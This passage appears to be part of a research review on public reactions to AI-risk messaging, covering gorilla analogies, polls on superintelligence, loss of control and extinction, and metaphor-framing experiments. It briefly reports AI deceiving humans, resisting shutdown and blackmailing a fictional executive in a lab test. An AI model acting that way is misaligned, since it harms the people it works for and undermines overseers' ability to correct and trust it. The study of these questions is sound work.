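Concern rose after every kind of story, and it ended up higher among people who had read about an individual. The difference was small (0.06 points on the concern scale) but unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.016). Participants also rated the stories about individuals as more vivid, and in a statistical analysis this accounted for nearly all of the difference. That explanation is less certain than the main result because the researchers randomly assigned the type of victim but not the vividness. Something else about the stories could have affected both vividness and concern.

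The most compelling story was about a person harmed by an AI-designed nerve agent. It was also the only one set in a hypothetical future, so a danger apparently does not have to be real yet to seem vivid. The researchers recommend "compelling analogies that are easier to imagine", which could include the gorilla analogy, but they compared stories about individuals with statistics and did not test any analogies.

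Their result could even count against the usual animal comparison. It refers to gorillas as a species of many thousands, which is much closer to a statistic than to an identifiable victim. A speaker could instead describe one gorilla that lost its forest to loggers, but the listener might feel sorry only for the gorilla. The listener would have to transfer that concern to humanity, a step that a story about a human victim does not require.

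*The As-If Machine* (Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues, October 2026) describes a system meant to make distant dangers personal. People use it to write a story about their own lives in an imagined future, with suggestions from an AI. One experiment (1,007 participants) was about cuts to science funding, and another (894 participants) was about a cyberattack on satellites. Control groups read a story by an expert on the same issue or used the system to write about something unrelated, such as meeting a celebrity.

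In both experiments, writing a personal story reduced psychological distance, the feeling that something is remote from one's own life. Compared with the expert's story, it reduced distance by 0.36 standard deviations for science funding and 0.38 for satellites. Despite these similar reductions, attitudes to policy shifted by 0.54 standard deviations for satellites but only 0.16 for science funding, perhaps because people already had firmer opinions about science funding.

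Both experiments bear on the third barrier that Trippenbach and colleagues proposed, although neither was about AI as a danger. People can come to see an event that nobody has experienced as personally relevant, but this took participants six or seven minutes of writing about their own job, family or commute. An animal comparison offers a concrete picture without those personal details. Details can also make a story seem implausible. In the satellite experiment, 29 of the 78 substantive complaints were about implausibility, and one participant found the story "a bit too doomsday to be believable".

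### Animal comparisons in the test materials

None of these researchers set out to test an animal comparison. The table lists the details of each study's materials found in its main text, and does the same for two smaller experiments that compared several warnings about AI.

| Study | What participants read, heard or wrote | Animal comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Trippenbach and colleagues | 18 short messages on six themes | None described |
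| Hoes and Gilardi | Sets of five headlines with opening texts | None described |
| Kestin and Soares | A talk, a conversation and audience questions | None described |
| Ward and colleagues | Stories with an individual victim or statistics | None among the topics named |
| Ashkinaze and colleagues | Stories about science funding, satellites or unrelated events | None described |
| Wilson | Four explanations of catastrophic AI risk | None, but one story calls AIs a species |
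| *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* | Three warnings and an ordinary news article | None described |

Hoes and Gilardi measured the combined effect of five headlines, so even if one of them mentioned a gorilla, the results could not show what effect the mention had. The effect of any single remark at the Harvard event can't be isolated either.

Wilson, an advocate of public outreach on AI, came closest to testing the second species argument. In a pilot study, 100 people each read one of four texts. One was an analogy in which an eight-year-old inherits a trillion-dollar company and must hire an adult to run it, without being able to tell honest applicants from schemers. Like the gorilla, the child is at the mercy of someone more capable, but the child is human and does the hiring. Another was a story about humans gradually losing control of AI. It ends with civilization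 containing "two different advanced species", humans and AIs, with the AIs holding essentially all the power.

The story about losing control raised concern the most, by an average of 1.88 points on Wilson's scale, and the text on how AI interprets its goals raised it the least, by 1.24. With about 25 readers each, the differences among the four texts were not statistically significant (p = 0.18). The story also describes years of safety incidents and competition between companies before it mentions species, so any of these could have caused the increase.

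Overall, 79% of Wilson's participants reported becoming more concerned, whereas only 20% of those in the main AI Impacts round raised their estimate. The two studies used different texts and asked different questions. Wilson, unlike AI Impacts, asked people directly how the reading had affected them, and some may have reported more concern out of politeness.

The other small experiment, in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, tested specialists. Severin Field randomly assigned them a passage by Russell, one of two other warnings about technology, or a news article that did not mention existential risk. They rated their agreement with nine statements before and after reading. Readers found Russell's passage the most convincing, but their opinions barely changed and the differences between passages were not significant. Field suggests the specialists already held firm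 worldviews. That may be right, but only 87 people reached the final part of the survey, about 22 per passage, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect.

Field divides the specialists into those who see AI as a controllable tool and those who see it as an uncontrollable agent, and says the second group thinks of future AIs as more like species than tools. None of the nine statements mentions species, so this is Field's interpretation of their answers. If Field is right, a comparison with gorillas would make most sense to specialists who were already worried, while those who see AI as a tool would reject it because it treats AI as a species.

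## Polls on how superintelligence would treat people

When a speaker says that AI will treat people the way people treat gorillas, most listeners already have some idea of what AI would do. A YouGov poll of 2,082 British adults, conducted on December 1–4, 2023, seems to have come closest to measuring that idea. YouGov asked how a hypothetical superintelligence, "more intellectually capable than even the smartest human beings", would treat people, and 42% of respondents said poorly, while 15% said well.

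YouGov's article does not break down the remaining 43%, about as many as expected poor treatment. They may have said that they didn't know, or that AI would treat people neither well nor badly. An animal comparison offers people who don't know what to expect a picture of how a superintelligence would behave, while those who expect indifference already agree with the Big Think speaker, who said that humans don't care enough about gorillas.

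YouGov also asked how people would treat an AI that could think or feel like a human. Half expected people to treat it poorly and 15% expected them to treat it well, even though 53% thought humans would have a great deal or a fair amount of responsibility to treat a human-level AI well. Animal comparisons suggest that AI would treat humans the way humans treat weaker creatures, so people who think humans treat weaker creatures badly have reason to find the comparisons alarming. But this poll asked about the treatment of AI, and respondents may think humans treat dogs better than they would treat a machine.

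In the same survey, YouGov found that 47% were comfortable with AI less intelligent than the average person, 37% with human-level AI and 26% with AI more intelligent than the average person. Only 15% expected a superintelligence to treat people well, so at least 11% of the sample were comfortable with AI smarter than the average person without expecting good treatment from a superintelligence. Some of them may have assumed that AI would never have the power to treat people well or badly.

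### Why the figures do not measure benign readings

On the treatment question, which didn't mention animals, between 15% and 58% of Britons expected superintelligence to treat people kindly. The upper figure assumes that all of the unexplained 43% expected kindness. The same limits would apply to the share of people who read an animal comparison as benign only if the comparison left everyone's expectations unchanged, but speakers use it to change them.

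The comparison could shift opinion in either direction. Some of the 15% may have pictured a superintelligence as an obedient assistant, and would learn from the comparison that AI would be in charge. Others may have expected AI to kill people, and could be relieved by the prospect of living like a gorilla in a reserve. Good treatment alone may also not make a fate acceptable.

Suppose 1,000 listeners hold the same views as the British sample, and 40% of those who expected good treatment, 5% of those who expected poor treatment and 10% of the rest think the comparison describes an acceptable fate. That would be 60 people who expected good treatment, 21 who expected poor treatment and 43 others, for a total of 124. This is about 12% of the audience, below the supposed minimum of 15%, and just over half of them had not expected good treatment.

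The figures are also three years old, and more recent polls have asked only related questions. King's College London (2026) surveyed 2,000 people in the UK aged 16 and over from April 16 to 22, 2026, and found that 41% were afraid of AI and 24% thought it was positive for humanity. YouGov (2026) found that 23% of US citizens trusted AI a great deal or a fair amount to make ethical decisions, while 64% trusted it not much or not at all. An AI that controlled what happened to humans would constantly make such decisions, so this may be the nearest recent American counterpart to the British question. But respondents were probably thinking of today's chatbots, which don't control anyone.

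### Loss of control and extinction in recent polls

American polls since 2025 have mostly covered control and extinction, with widely differing results. In August 2025, YouGov (2025) found that 16% of citizens put robots or AI among the most likely causes of human extinction. Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73% of adults in September 2026 were concerned about AI threatening human survival. The table adds a YouGov (2025) poll for Yahoo, the 2026 YouGov poll on ethical decisions, and a YouGov poll for *The Economist*. It also includes Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), a survey published by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI.

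| Poll | Dates and sample | What it asked about | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov | August 14–16, 2025; 1,128 US citizens | Up to three likeliest causes of human extinction | 16% chose robots or AI, 55% nuclear war |
| Bryson Gillette | September 29–October 5, 2025; 2,000 US adults | Whether potential extinction is a good reason not to develop superhuman AI | 66% good reason, 23% bad reason |
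| YouGov for Yahoo | October 23–27, 2025; 1,770 US adults | How likely it is that AI becomes too advanced for humans to control, and that it "will destroy humanity" | 63% and 53% somewhat or very likely |
| YouGov | March 31–April 2, 2026; 1,099 US citizens | Concern that AI "will cause the end of the human race on Earth" | 45% concerned, 38% not, 18% unsure |
| YouGov for *The Economist* | May 29–June 1, 2026; Americans | Whether everyone on Earth will die if anybody builds superintelligence | 22% agree, 50% disagree |
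| Quinnipiac University | Published September 30, 2026; US adults | Concern that future AI "could potentially threaten human survival" | 73% concerned, 25% not |

Much of the spread in the results comes from the questions. In the August 2025 poll, respondents could choose only three threats from a list that also included nuclear war, climate change and pandemics, so someone very worried about AI could still leave it out. The statement in the *Economist* poll presents death as certain, so someone who thinks a superintelligence would have a 60% chance of killing everyone ought to disagree with it. YouGov concludes from the result that most Americans don't see AI as an existential threat. That goes too far, because moderately worried people should give the same answer as people who aren't worried.

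The gap between 45% in YouGov's spring 2026 poll and 73% in Quinnipiac's that September is harder to explain. A threat that "could potentially" arise is easier to worry about than an end that AI "will cause". Also, 18% of YouGov's respondents were unsure, while only about 2% of Quinnipiac's gave no answer either way. Among people who took a side, the shares are 54% and 74%, so uncertainty accounts for about 8 of the 28 points.

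Some of the rest could be a real change in opinion. Jacob Coxon's widely read resignation post appeared between the two polls, and Quinnipiac mentions recent warnings about rogue AI agents. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) describes such a change in its title. *Three out of four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* (Lange, 2026) reports a Reuters/Ipsos poll that ended on September 20, in which 39% thought AI was having a negative impact on society, up from 36% a month earlier. But Quinnipiac found that 53% expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives in September, little changed since March. General opinion of AI therefore doesn't seem to have moved nearly enough to explain a 20-point gap, although fear for human survival could have risen separately.

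The difference between the two Yahoo figures is the most useful result for animal comparisons. 63% of respondents thought AI would probably escape human control and 53% thought it would probably destroy humanity, so at least 10% expected the first without expecting the second. The share could be as high as 47%, because the published totals do not show how far the two groups overlap. These respondents' answers leave open a future in which humans, like gorillas, survive without being in charge. The totals do not show whether they would mind. YouGov could narrow the range by counting how many people gave each combination of answers.

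However, respondents may not have thought very hard about each statement. According to Android Central's *AI can do a lot of things*, 61% also said it was likely that AI would never surpass human intelligence. So at least 24% must have considered it likely both that AI would never become smarter than humans and that it would become too intellectually advanced for humans to control. Someone could just about hold both views, but it seems more probable that many people will call almost any plausible-sounding statement "somewhat likely".

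Respondents who said that AI would destroy humanity may also have meant different things by it. Jerry Hildenbrand, who wrote the Android Central column, would have answered mostly as the majority did, and even suggests that humanity could go the way of the dodo. But he describes a future in which scammers and fabricated content make society unlivable, which could happen without a machine taking control.

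Many Americans seem to worry more about people misusing AI than about AI acting on its own. When Quinnipiac asked respondents to choose, 52% were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity and 33% about autonomous AI agents doing so. The question did not measure how many people worry about both, and CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that most Americans worry about AI models acting on their own to harm people. Animal comparisons describe only the danger from autonomous AI, which fewer Quinnipiac respondents chose. The Quinnipiac result fits the AI Impacts survey, in which the argument that AI would give some people too much power was among those that raised estimates most.

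The spring 2026 YouGov poll is more encouraging for speakers who use the comparison. In it, 80% of respondents were concerned about a decline of human oversight in decision-making and 77% about an increase in human dependency on technology, compared with 45% about the end of the human race. The comparison is about control and dependence, so it may be closer to people's existing worries than a warning of extinction is. However, respondents may have thought of their phones when asked about "dependency on technology", and human oversight could decline a lot without leaving humans in a position like that of gorillas.

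In Bryson Gillette's survey, 66% of respondents said that AI becoming impossible to control was a good reason not to develop superhuman AI, the same share as for extinction. Before answering, they read a description of superhuman AI as far better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks and able to outmaneuver human organizations. The equal shares could mean that people find loss of control as bad as extinction, in which case few would be open to a benign reading of it. But all six risks in the survey scored between 61% and 66%, including the "transformation of human society and values", so respondents may have been accepting any serious-sounding risk as a good reason. They endorsed benefits at a similar rate, with 67% saying that solving all major scientific challenges was a good reason to develop superhuman AI.

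People who scored well on the survey's quiz about what AI can already do were more likely to call extinction a good reason (79%, against 48% of those with low scores). This could mean that knowledge makes people more concerned, but people who already thought AI was dangerous had an advantage on the quiz, because its correct answers included that AI can already deceive humans and act to prevent its own shutdown.

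Polls showing opposition to building superintelligence don't measure what people think life under it would be like either. In Bryson Gillette's survey, 30% thought nobody should ever develop superhuman AI. A year later, Mousicos (2026), in *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week*, reported that over half of US voters opposed companies building superintelligent AI. Someone could oppose it because they fear losing their job, without ever having considered how a superintelligence would treat people.

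None of these polls asked whether AI would treat people like pets, zoo animals or wildlife, and there may be no poll that does.

### Reasons for rejecting the extinction statement

The Rethink Priorities study of why people reject an extinction warning shows how they picture AI in their own words. In 2023, the researchers asked 1,101 American adults, recruited through the survey platform Prolific, whether they agreed with the warning, a Center for AI Safety statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside other risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. Respondents then explained their answers. Two researchers sorted the explanations of the 342 people who disagreed by theme, and one explanation could count toward several themes.

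The most common theme, in 36% of the explanations, was that other priorities mattered more. Another 23.4% rejected the idea that AI would cause extinction, and 21.6% said that AI was not a threat yet. The belief that humans would control AI and the benefits of AI each appeared in 8.8%. Only 2.9% dismissed the fear as science fiction, and two people pointed out that AI has no body.

An animal comparison would not answer the most common objections, because it gives no reason to put AI ahead of climate change and no indication of when AI will overtake humans. One objector pointed out that Siri couldn't reliably take down a text message. Such remarks may be less common now, but in the *Economist* poll of mid-2026, 43% of Americans still thought AI was worse than humans at thinking and reasoning, while 17% thought it was better.

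The gorilla comparison applies directly to the belief in human control, because it implies that the less capable species doesn't get to decide. But several of these objectors gave a reason it doesn't address. They said that people program AI and it can only do what they program it to do, whereas gorillas did not program humans. A speaker would have to explain separately why building a system does not guarantee control over it.

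The comparison might be more persuasive to those who rejected extinction specifically. Some of them were worried about AI in other ways, and one wrote that governments using AI on their own people were a much greater danger. A warning that humans could lose control and survive conflicts less with their views than a warning that everyone will die.

None of the themes is that AI would treat people kindly. The closest theme is benefits, but the comments Rethink Priorities quotes under it describe people using AI to improve daily life or humanity's chances of survival, with humans still in charge. The researchers reported a theme that only two people mentioned, so they would probably have reported kind treatment if more than a handful had raised it. If none of the 342 objectors mentioned it, the share of similar objectors who would is unlikely to exceed 0.9%.

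This is weaker evidence against benign readings than it seems. The statement was only about extinction, so respondents had little reason to consider whether life under AI would be pleasant. Anyone who expected AI to be kind could have written just that it would not cause extinction. The researchers also didn't sort the explanations of people who agreed with the statement or had no opinion.

Rethink Priorities warns that comparing AI with other major threats might provoke a backlash, either because people care strongly about the other threats or because the comparison doesn't seem credible. Many objectors argued about the comparison, and one wrote that AI was "not nuclear war bad". Some readers may also take the word "alongside" in the statement to mean that AI is exactly as important as nuclear war, and others only that it belongs on the same list.

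The researchers say that their data do not show such a backlash. A person can reject the comparison with nuclear war and remain just as worried about AI as before. Nobody read a version of the statement without the comparison, so the study could not have detected a backlash.

An animal comparison does not rank AI against other threats, so it should not provoke this objection. It could provoke a similar one, because listeners must again decide how far the speaker means the comparison to apply. Someone who hears that humans will be like gorillas may reply that AI won't need our forests, which would shift the discussion from AI to gorillas.

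Rethink Priorities acknowledges that all these explanations may also be rationalizations. People often don't know why they hold an opinion and give a plausible reason when asked. A respondent who dislikes alarming predictions might write that climate change is more urgent. Others may have several reasons but mention only one, so answering that one would not change their minds. For the same reason, a pleasant picture of life with AI could influence people who never mention it. Rethink Priorities therefore recommends testing different messages in experiments, which would show whether changing the message changes people's opinions, whatever reasons they give.

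## Experiments on metaphors, animals and descriptions of AI

To study metaphors, psychologists have run many experiments of the kind that Rethink Priorities recommends, though few concern AI. A metaphor can affect a judgment without adding any facts. People know roughly what to do about a wild beast, so those who hear crime described as one may think of hunting and cages before poverty or schools. In *Metaphors We Think With*, Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2011) recount how police pursuing a serial rapist kept information secret to set traps. A scholar who analyzed the case concluded that the officers were so absorbed in the role of hunters that they neglected to warn the community, and that a warning could have prevented some of the 11 attacks.

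The comparison with gorillas draws attention to the power that a more capable species has over a less capable one, and away from the fact that gorillas did not design humans. Gorillas benefit when humans show restraint, for example by creating reserves and punishing poachers, so a listener who applies the same reasoning to AI will hope for a superintelligence that treats people kindly. A speaker who wants people not to build one has to add that they have a choice, which gorillas never had, as Carlsmith's line about chimpanzees inventing humans does.

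### Crime as a beast or a virus

Before testing any metaphors, Thibodeau and Boroditsky asked 28 people how to deal with a real virus infecting a city or a real beast preying on it. Everyone who imagined the virus wanted to find its source and stop it from spreading, and everyone who imagined the beast wanted to catch it and then kill or cage it. From these answers, the researchers could predict which solutions each metaphor should lead people to favor. For the gorilla comparison, the equivalent step would be to ask people what a gorilla's life is like and what would improve it.

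In the first experiment, 485 students read a paragraph about rising crime in the fictional city of Addison. Half read that crime was a "wild beast preying on" the city, and the other half read that it was a "virus infecting" the city. Both versions gave the same crime figures. The students then suggested what Addison should do, and two people who did not know which version each student had read sorted the suggestions into law enforcement and social reform. Enforcement made up 74% of the suggestions from students who had read about a beast and 56% of those from students who had read about a virus.

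A second experiment, with 253 people recruited online, changed only the word "beast" or "virus" in the opening sentence. The results were close to those of the first experiment, at 71% for "beast" and 54% for "virus". Many participants had suggested more police, which could mean catching criminals or deterring crime, so the researchers re-sorted these answers using another question about the role of a police officer. The figures were then 59% and 37%, a wider gap.

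The third experiment tested whether the words alone caused the effect. Participants gave a synonym for "beast" or "virus" and then read the report without a metaphor. The two groups favored enforcement equally, at about 50% on the re-sorted measure. This suggests that a metaphor affects people only when they apply it to the subject, and that both metaphors had moved opinion, in opposite directions. But the third experiment used a separate set of volunteers, so they are only a rough comparison group for the second.

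The position of the metaphor seemed to matter too. When it came in the first sentence, 40% of the beast group and 22% of the virus group chose to investigate the police or the prisons rather than schools or the economy. When it came in the last sentence, the figures were 31% and 36%, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Thibodeau and Boroditsky conclude that an early metaphor shapes how people understand what they read afterwards. If they are right, the gorilla comparison would have less effect at the end of a warning than at the beginning.

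When asked which part of the report had influenced them most, only 3% of participants in the first experiment and 7% in the second picked the metaphor, while most picked the crime figures. Leaving out those who picked the metaphor did not change the results. Asking listeners what persuaded them therefore cannot show a researcher whether the gorilla comparison made a difference.

These experiments measured which solution people preferred, not how worried they were. A gorilla comparison might likewise change what people want done about AI, for example from retraining workers to halting development, without changing how dangerous they think it is. A survey that measures only how likely people think a catastrophe is would not detect that change.

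### A larger follow-up that found no effect

*Natural Language Metaphors Covertly Influence Reasoning* (Thibodeau and Boroditsky, 2013) reported that the two metaphors also affected people who chose from a list of solutions. *When Do Natural Language Metaphors Influence Reasoning?* (Steen, Reijnierse and Burgers, 2014) followed up with four experiments and did not find the effect.

They added a third group, which read that crime was a "problem", to see what people chose without the metaphor. Half the participants read a version without the text's other figurative phrases, such as the city's weakened "defense systems", in case those had kept the beast or the virus in readers' minds. In the first two experiments, participants also ranked the solutions before reading. The first experiment was in Dutch, about the real city of Almere, and the other three were in English, about Addison.

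The first three experiments had about 250 participants each, which was enough to detect a medium-sized effect but gave less than a 30% chance of detecting a small one. The researchers calculated that an 80% chance of detecting a small effect required at least 967 people, and they used 1,026 in the fourth experiment. Enforcement was the first choice of 53% of those who read about a beast, 55% of those who read about a virus and 56% of those who read about a problem.

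The difference between the beast and virus metaphors has a margin of error of about 7 percentage points, so the beast metaphor could have raised support for enforcement by as much as 5 points or lowered it by as much as 10. The one-word experiment of 2011 found a rise of 17 points with a margin of about 12, so the true rise could be as low as 5. The two results are only just compatible, and only if the effect is far smaller than the original estimate.

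The experiments also measured responses differently. People in the earlier one made their own suggestions, while Steen and colleagues used the five options from the 2013 study. Three of these counted as enforcement, but someone thinking of a virus might well choose one of the three, which was to set up neighborhood watch programs and do more community outreach. This overlap could hide part of a real effect, although the 2013 study had found an effect with the same options.

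In both experiments that measured opinions before and after reading, support for enforcement rose whichever version people read. On a scale from 0 to 2, the average rose from 1.16 to 1.44 in the Netherlands and from 0.75 to 1.15 in the United States. Steen and colleagues attribute this to simply reading about crime. It may also have come from the questions, because participants were first asked about the country's ten largest cities and then about a single city where crime was rising fast. A researcher who had used only the beast version, with no comparison group, might have attributed the whole rise to the metaphor.

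Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2015), in *Measuring Effects of Metaphor in a Dynamic Opinion Landscape*, found that Americans' opinions on crime had shifted since the first studies but were still influenced by the metaphors. The researchers who discovered the effect have found it repeatedly, but an independent group with a larger sample did not. Together, these results suggest that changing one word has a small effect at most, or one that depends on conditions nobody has identified.

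One condition that Steen and colleagues propose would make the gorilla comparison more likely to influence people. Some researchers think a metaphor affects people only when they need it to understand the subject. Most people already understand crime, but far fewer have a clear idea of what living alongside a superintelligence would be like, so they may rely more on whatever comparison a speaker provides. For subjects remote from people's lives, a metaphor might also create an opinion where there was none, which should be easier than changing one.

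Animal comparisons also tend to be more elaborate than a single word. In their 2019 meta-analysis *Metaphorical framing in political discourse through words vs. concepts*, which combines the results of earlier studies, Brugman, Burgers and Vis distinguish metaphors made of individual words from those that work at the level of concepts. They note that previous overviews had mostly covered the first kind. The failure of a one-word metaphor, such as calling crime a beast, is therefore weak evidence against Russell's gorilla problem, which requires people to reason about a relationship between species.

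Experiments may also use tamer metaphors than politicians do. *The Effects of Metaphorical Framing on Political Persuasion* (2017), a review of 109 studies, compares research that infers the effects of metaphors from political texts with research that measures people's responses. The metaphors in the political texts were typically more negative and more extreme. A warning that humanity will end up like an endangered ape is closer to those metaphors than to most that researchers have tested on people.

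### When the audience is the animal

Most research on animal metaphors in politics is about comparing other people to animals. Stephen Utych's *How Dehumanization Influences Attitudes toward Immigrants* (2018) found that language describing immigrants as less than human made attitudes toward immigration more negative, partly by arousing anger and disgust. This does not show that comparing humans to gorillas will arouse similar feelings about AI.

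In that kind of rhetoric, listeners belong to the group that remains human and looks down on the animal, and the metaphor reduces their sympathy for whoever is compared to it. In the gorilla comparison, the listeners are the animal, and the speaker needs them to sympathize with it. If the comparison lowered people's regard for the animal's side, as animal metaphors do with immigrants, they would think less of humanity, and AI would look better as a result.

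Listeners also have different reasons to accept or reject the two comparisons. Someone who already dislikes immigrants loses nothing by accepting a comparison that insults immigrants. Accepting a comparison of oneself to a gorilla means accepting a loss of status, so people may look for a reason to reject it, such as that humans have language and laws and can switch AI off. Some may reject it because they feel insulted, whatever they think of AI.

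The crime experiments also differ from warnings that compare humans to chimpanzees. They described crime as a beast and readers were its possible victims, so the equivalent metaphor would present AI as a dangerous animal that people must catch or cage. If the beast metaphor does work, that supports calling AI a tiger but is little evidence about the chimpanzee comparison.

### The animals people think of themselves

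When Americans choose their own metaphors for AI, a few compare AI itself to an animal. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *From tools to thieves*, collected 11,790 usable answers between May 2023 and August 2024 from people recruited through Prolific. Each participant completed the sentence "AI is like" and gave a reason. The researchers sorted most of the answers into 20 groups, first with software and then using their own judgment. The largest groups were tools and brains, with about 10% each. Animals made up 2%, or 210 answers.

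The published examples describe animals that live with people. One participant compared AI to a dog learning tricks for rewards, and another to a tame wolf, "really cool" but potentially dangerous. None of the examples puts humans in the animal's place. A few people may have made that comparison among the about 1,160 answers that did not fit any group, but it was clearly not common. Participants were also unlikely to make it because they were asked for the best metaphor for how AI works, not for what AI might do to humanity.

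Cheng and colleagues estimated how warm and how competent AI seemed in each answer by measuring how close the answer's meaning was to lists of words for traits such as friendliness or ability. On average, the animal group scored above zero for both, as did every other group except thieves, which scored below zero for warmth. People who mentioned animals may still have been afraid, because a single score cannot show both affection and fear. One answer that the researchers list as warm compares AI to a dog that can be gentle and loving but "may suddenly bite".

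Over the period, the average warmth of the metaphors rose by 41%, while their average competence fell by 8%. Americans increasingly described AI as friendlier and slightly less able, whereas a speaker who compares humans to gorillas needs the audience to accept that AI will be far more able than humans. However, the most recent answers are more than two years old, and AI systems have become much more capable since then.

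The table shows how differently the four kinds of animal metaphor place the audience.

| Metaphor | Who or what is the animal | The audience's position | What it may bring to mind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crime as a beast | Crime | Possible prey, or hunter | Catching it, then killing or caging it |
| Immigrants as animals | Another group of people | Human onlooker | Anger and disgust |
| AI as a dog or tame wolf | AI | Owner or trainer | Training it and watching for bites |
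| Humans as gorillas or pets | The audience | The animal | Being hunted, ignored, protected or looked after |

Someone who thinks of AI as a dog must reverse the roles of pet and owner to follow a warning that humans will become pets. The reversal could make the warning memorable, or it could make it seem absurd, since the listener is used to giving AI orders. Cheng and colleagues' data cannot show which reaction is more common, because nobody in their study heard a warning.

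Experts rarely seem to put humans in the animal's place either. The Institute for Law & AI's *AI is Like…* lists 55 analogies for AI, including an organism, an alien, a weapon and a slave. The list includes "animal", but as an analogy for AI, not for humans. The entry closest to the second species argument is AI as the "next evolutionary stage or successor". The list is not exhaustive, so the gorilla's absence shows only that it is not among the most familiar analogies in debates about AI policy.

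### Answering one analogy with another

Nobody disputed the metaphor in the crime experiments, but in a public argument a skeptic can reply with another comparison. *AI is Like…* describes this happening in lawsuits over image generators. The plaintiffs called the systems "sophisticated collage tools" that stored compressed copies of artworks. Others replied that the systems were more like an art inspector who takes every possible measurement of a picture, which would suggest that training on it was lawful. Each analogy implied a legal conclusion, so much of the dispute was about which one to use.

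A skeptic might also answer the gorilla comparison with another one, saying that AI will be to us what a calculator is to an accountant. The audience would then have to decide which comparison fits better. If superintelligent AI did end up treating humans as humans treat gorillas, the calculator analogy would have been wrong. The Institute for Law & AI argues that an analogy cannot really be wrong, only more or less suitable for a given purpose, but this doesn't hold for analogies used to make predictions.

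Experiments on animal comparisons have yet to include a reply of this kind. A simple version would give everyone the gorilla warning, then have one group read nothing more, a second read a rival analogy, and a third read an ordinary objection of the same length. The third group is needed because any objection might reduce concern, as the counterarguments in the AI Impacts survey seemed to. The experiment would show that analogies are especially vulnerable to other analogies only if concern fell more in the second group than in the third.

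### Metaphors for biased AI

The most extensive tests of metaphors for AI aimed to help people understand that AI can reproduce and worsen social bias. The FrameWorks Institute, a nonprofit that studies how to communicate about social issues, conducted interviews, discussion groups and surveys with 8,255 people in the United States from 2022 to 2024, and described them in *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026). The metaphors included amplifiers, steroids, telescopes, film plots, credit scores, rigged games, saws, shredded paper, echoes and data mining. None of the tested messages compared AI or humans to an animal, and none of the survey questions concerned extinction or loss of control.

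In the surveys, people read a short message or no message, then rated their agreement with a set of statements. A message using the metaphor that AI "amplifies" bias reduced agreement that AI is unbiased by 4.0% and raised agreement that biased AI causes harm by 3.6%. Only one of these changes was statistically significant.

The wording around the metaphor may have mattered more than the metaphor itself. FrameWorks tested one message that AI "echoes" the biases of society and another that it echoes the interests of powerful people. Agreement that biased generative AI causes harm rose by 1.8% with the first message, which was not statistically significant, and by 6.5% with the second, which was. FrameWorks therefore recommends tying the echo metaphor to power. However, it compared the messages with no message rather than with each other, so the results do not establish that the second worked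 better.

The comparison group read nothing, while the messages contained facts about biased data as well as a metaphor, so either the facts or the metaphor could have changed people's answers. The three surveys also tested 32 messages on several sets of questions. Even if no message had any effect, one or two of the 32 would probably appear to have a significant effect on any one measure.

FrameWorks also tested two messages meant to correct the belief that AI does not need humans. The messages described the people involved in designing, training and using AI, and reduced agreement with that belief by 4.4% and 6.2%. They also stated that AI lacks awareness or consciousness "like humans do". Readers who accept these messages may find it harder to think of AI as a second species, because a species does not depend on another one to design it and interpret its results. Campaigners who warn about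 biased software and those who warn about superintelligence could therefore undermine each other, though neither FrameWorks nor anyone using the gorilla comparison seems to have tested this.

### Humanlike wording and a text about catastrophe

The gorilla comparison may worry people only if they see AI as something like a species, so it matters whether descriptions can make AI seem more like a living thing. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* reports that humanlike wording made little difference. From January to May 2026, 718 Americans read seven or eight pages about chatbots or recommendation systems. The humanlike version said nobody understands how language models "think and make the decisions they do", while the other version referred to "the mechanisms behind them".

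The researchers compared changes in 13 measures, including views on losing control of AI, on AI replacing workers and on who is to blame when AI causes harm. They used Bayes factors, which are how many times more probable the data are if there is an effect than if there is not, or the reverse. When they combined the data for the two technologies, the evidence supported no effect of humanlike wording on 12 of the 13 measures and was inconclusive on the other.

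Another 97 people read what the researchers called the Doomsday packet. It contained extracts from an overview of catastrophic risks, a news report on the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton's departure from Google, and the AI company Anthropic's account of an experiment in which its model Claude tried to blackmail a fictional executive. The packet compared AI's potential power to that of nuclear weapons but did not compare humans to animals.

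After reading the packet of warnings, people had a much worse opinion of AI's impact on society. The Bayes factor was 147,324, so chance is not a plausible explanation. They also had less confidence in safety testing, with a Bayes factor of 37. The first result is more reliable because the researchers asked the same question before and after. For safety testing, they asked different questions each time, in a fixed order, and the later questions may have drawn more skeptical answers. Comparing these readers with those of the other packets, who answered the same questions, would show how much of the change came from the warnings.

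The result was inconclusive on loss of control, the subject closest to the gorilla problem. The before and after questions differed here as well, and the sample of 97 people was small. Readers may also have found Hinton's worries about false images and lost jobs, or the blackmail, more memorable than the passages about AI seeking power. The study shows that several pages of warnings can damage people's opinion of AI in one sitting, but it doesn't show that they make people expect to lose control of it.

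The packet may have made AI seem more like a person. Participants described a picture of someone talking to a chatbot before and after reading, and those who had read the warnings described the chatbot in more human terms the second time. The paper calls this evidence strong, but the Bayes factor was only 2.7, and elsewhere it calls a factor of 2.9 weak. At most, the result suggests that warnings about AI lead people to think of it as a creature with its own aims, which would make comparisons between species easier to accept.

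The researchers conclude that the substance of a text may matter more than its style. In a one-sentence warning, the gorilla comparison is most of the substance, because it conveys that AI will be in charge. At the end of a long article that has already explained why AI might take control, the comparison is closer to style, and this study gives little reason to expect it to have much effect.

### Companions, tools and machines

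A longer and more explicit description can change what people think AI is. In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2026), Chen, Kim and colleagues showed people one of three videos about language models, the systems behind chatbots. One video presented the models as machines by explaining how they generate text, another as tools by explaining what they are good for, and the third as companions with intentions of their own. Each lasted less than five minutes and had the same narrator, introduction and conclusion. A fourth group watched no video.

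The 470 participants then rated the extent to which language models had each of 40 mental capacities, such as forming intentions, remembering things or feeling tired. Those who had watched the companion video gave higher ratings than the other groups. The machine and tool videos did not change these ratings, but they did affect how people felt about the models and how much they trusted them. The researchers found the same pattern in a second study with 604 people nine months later.

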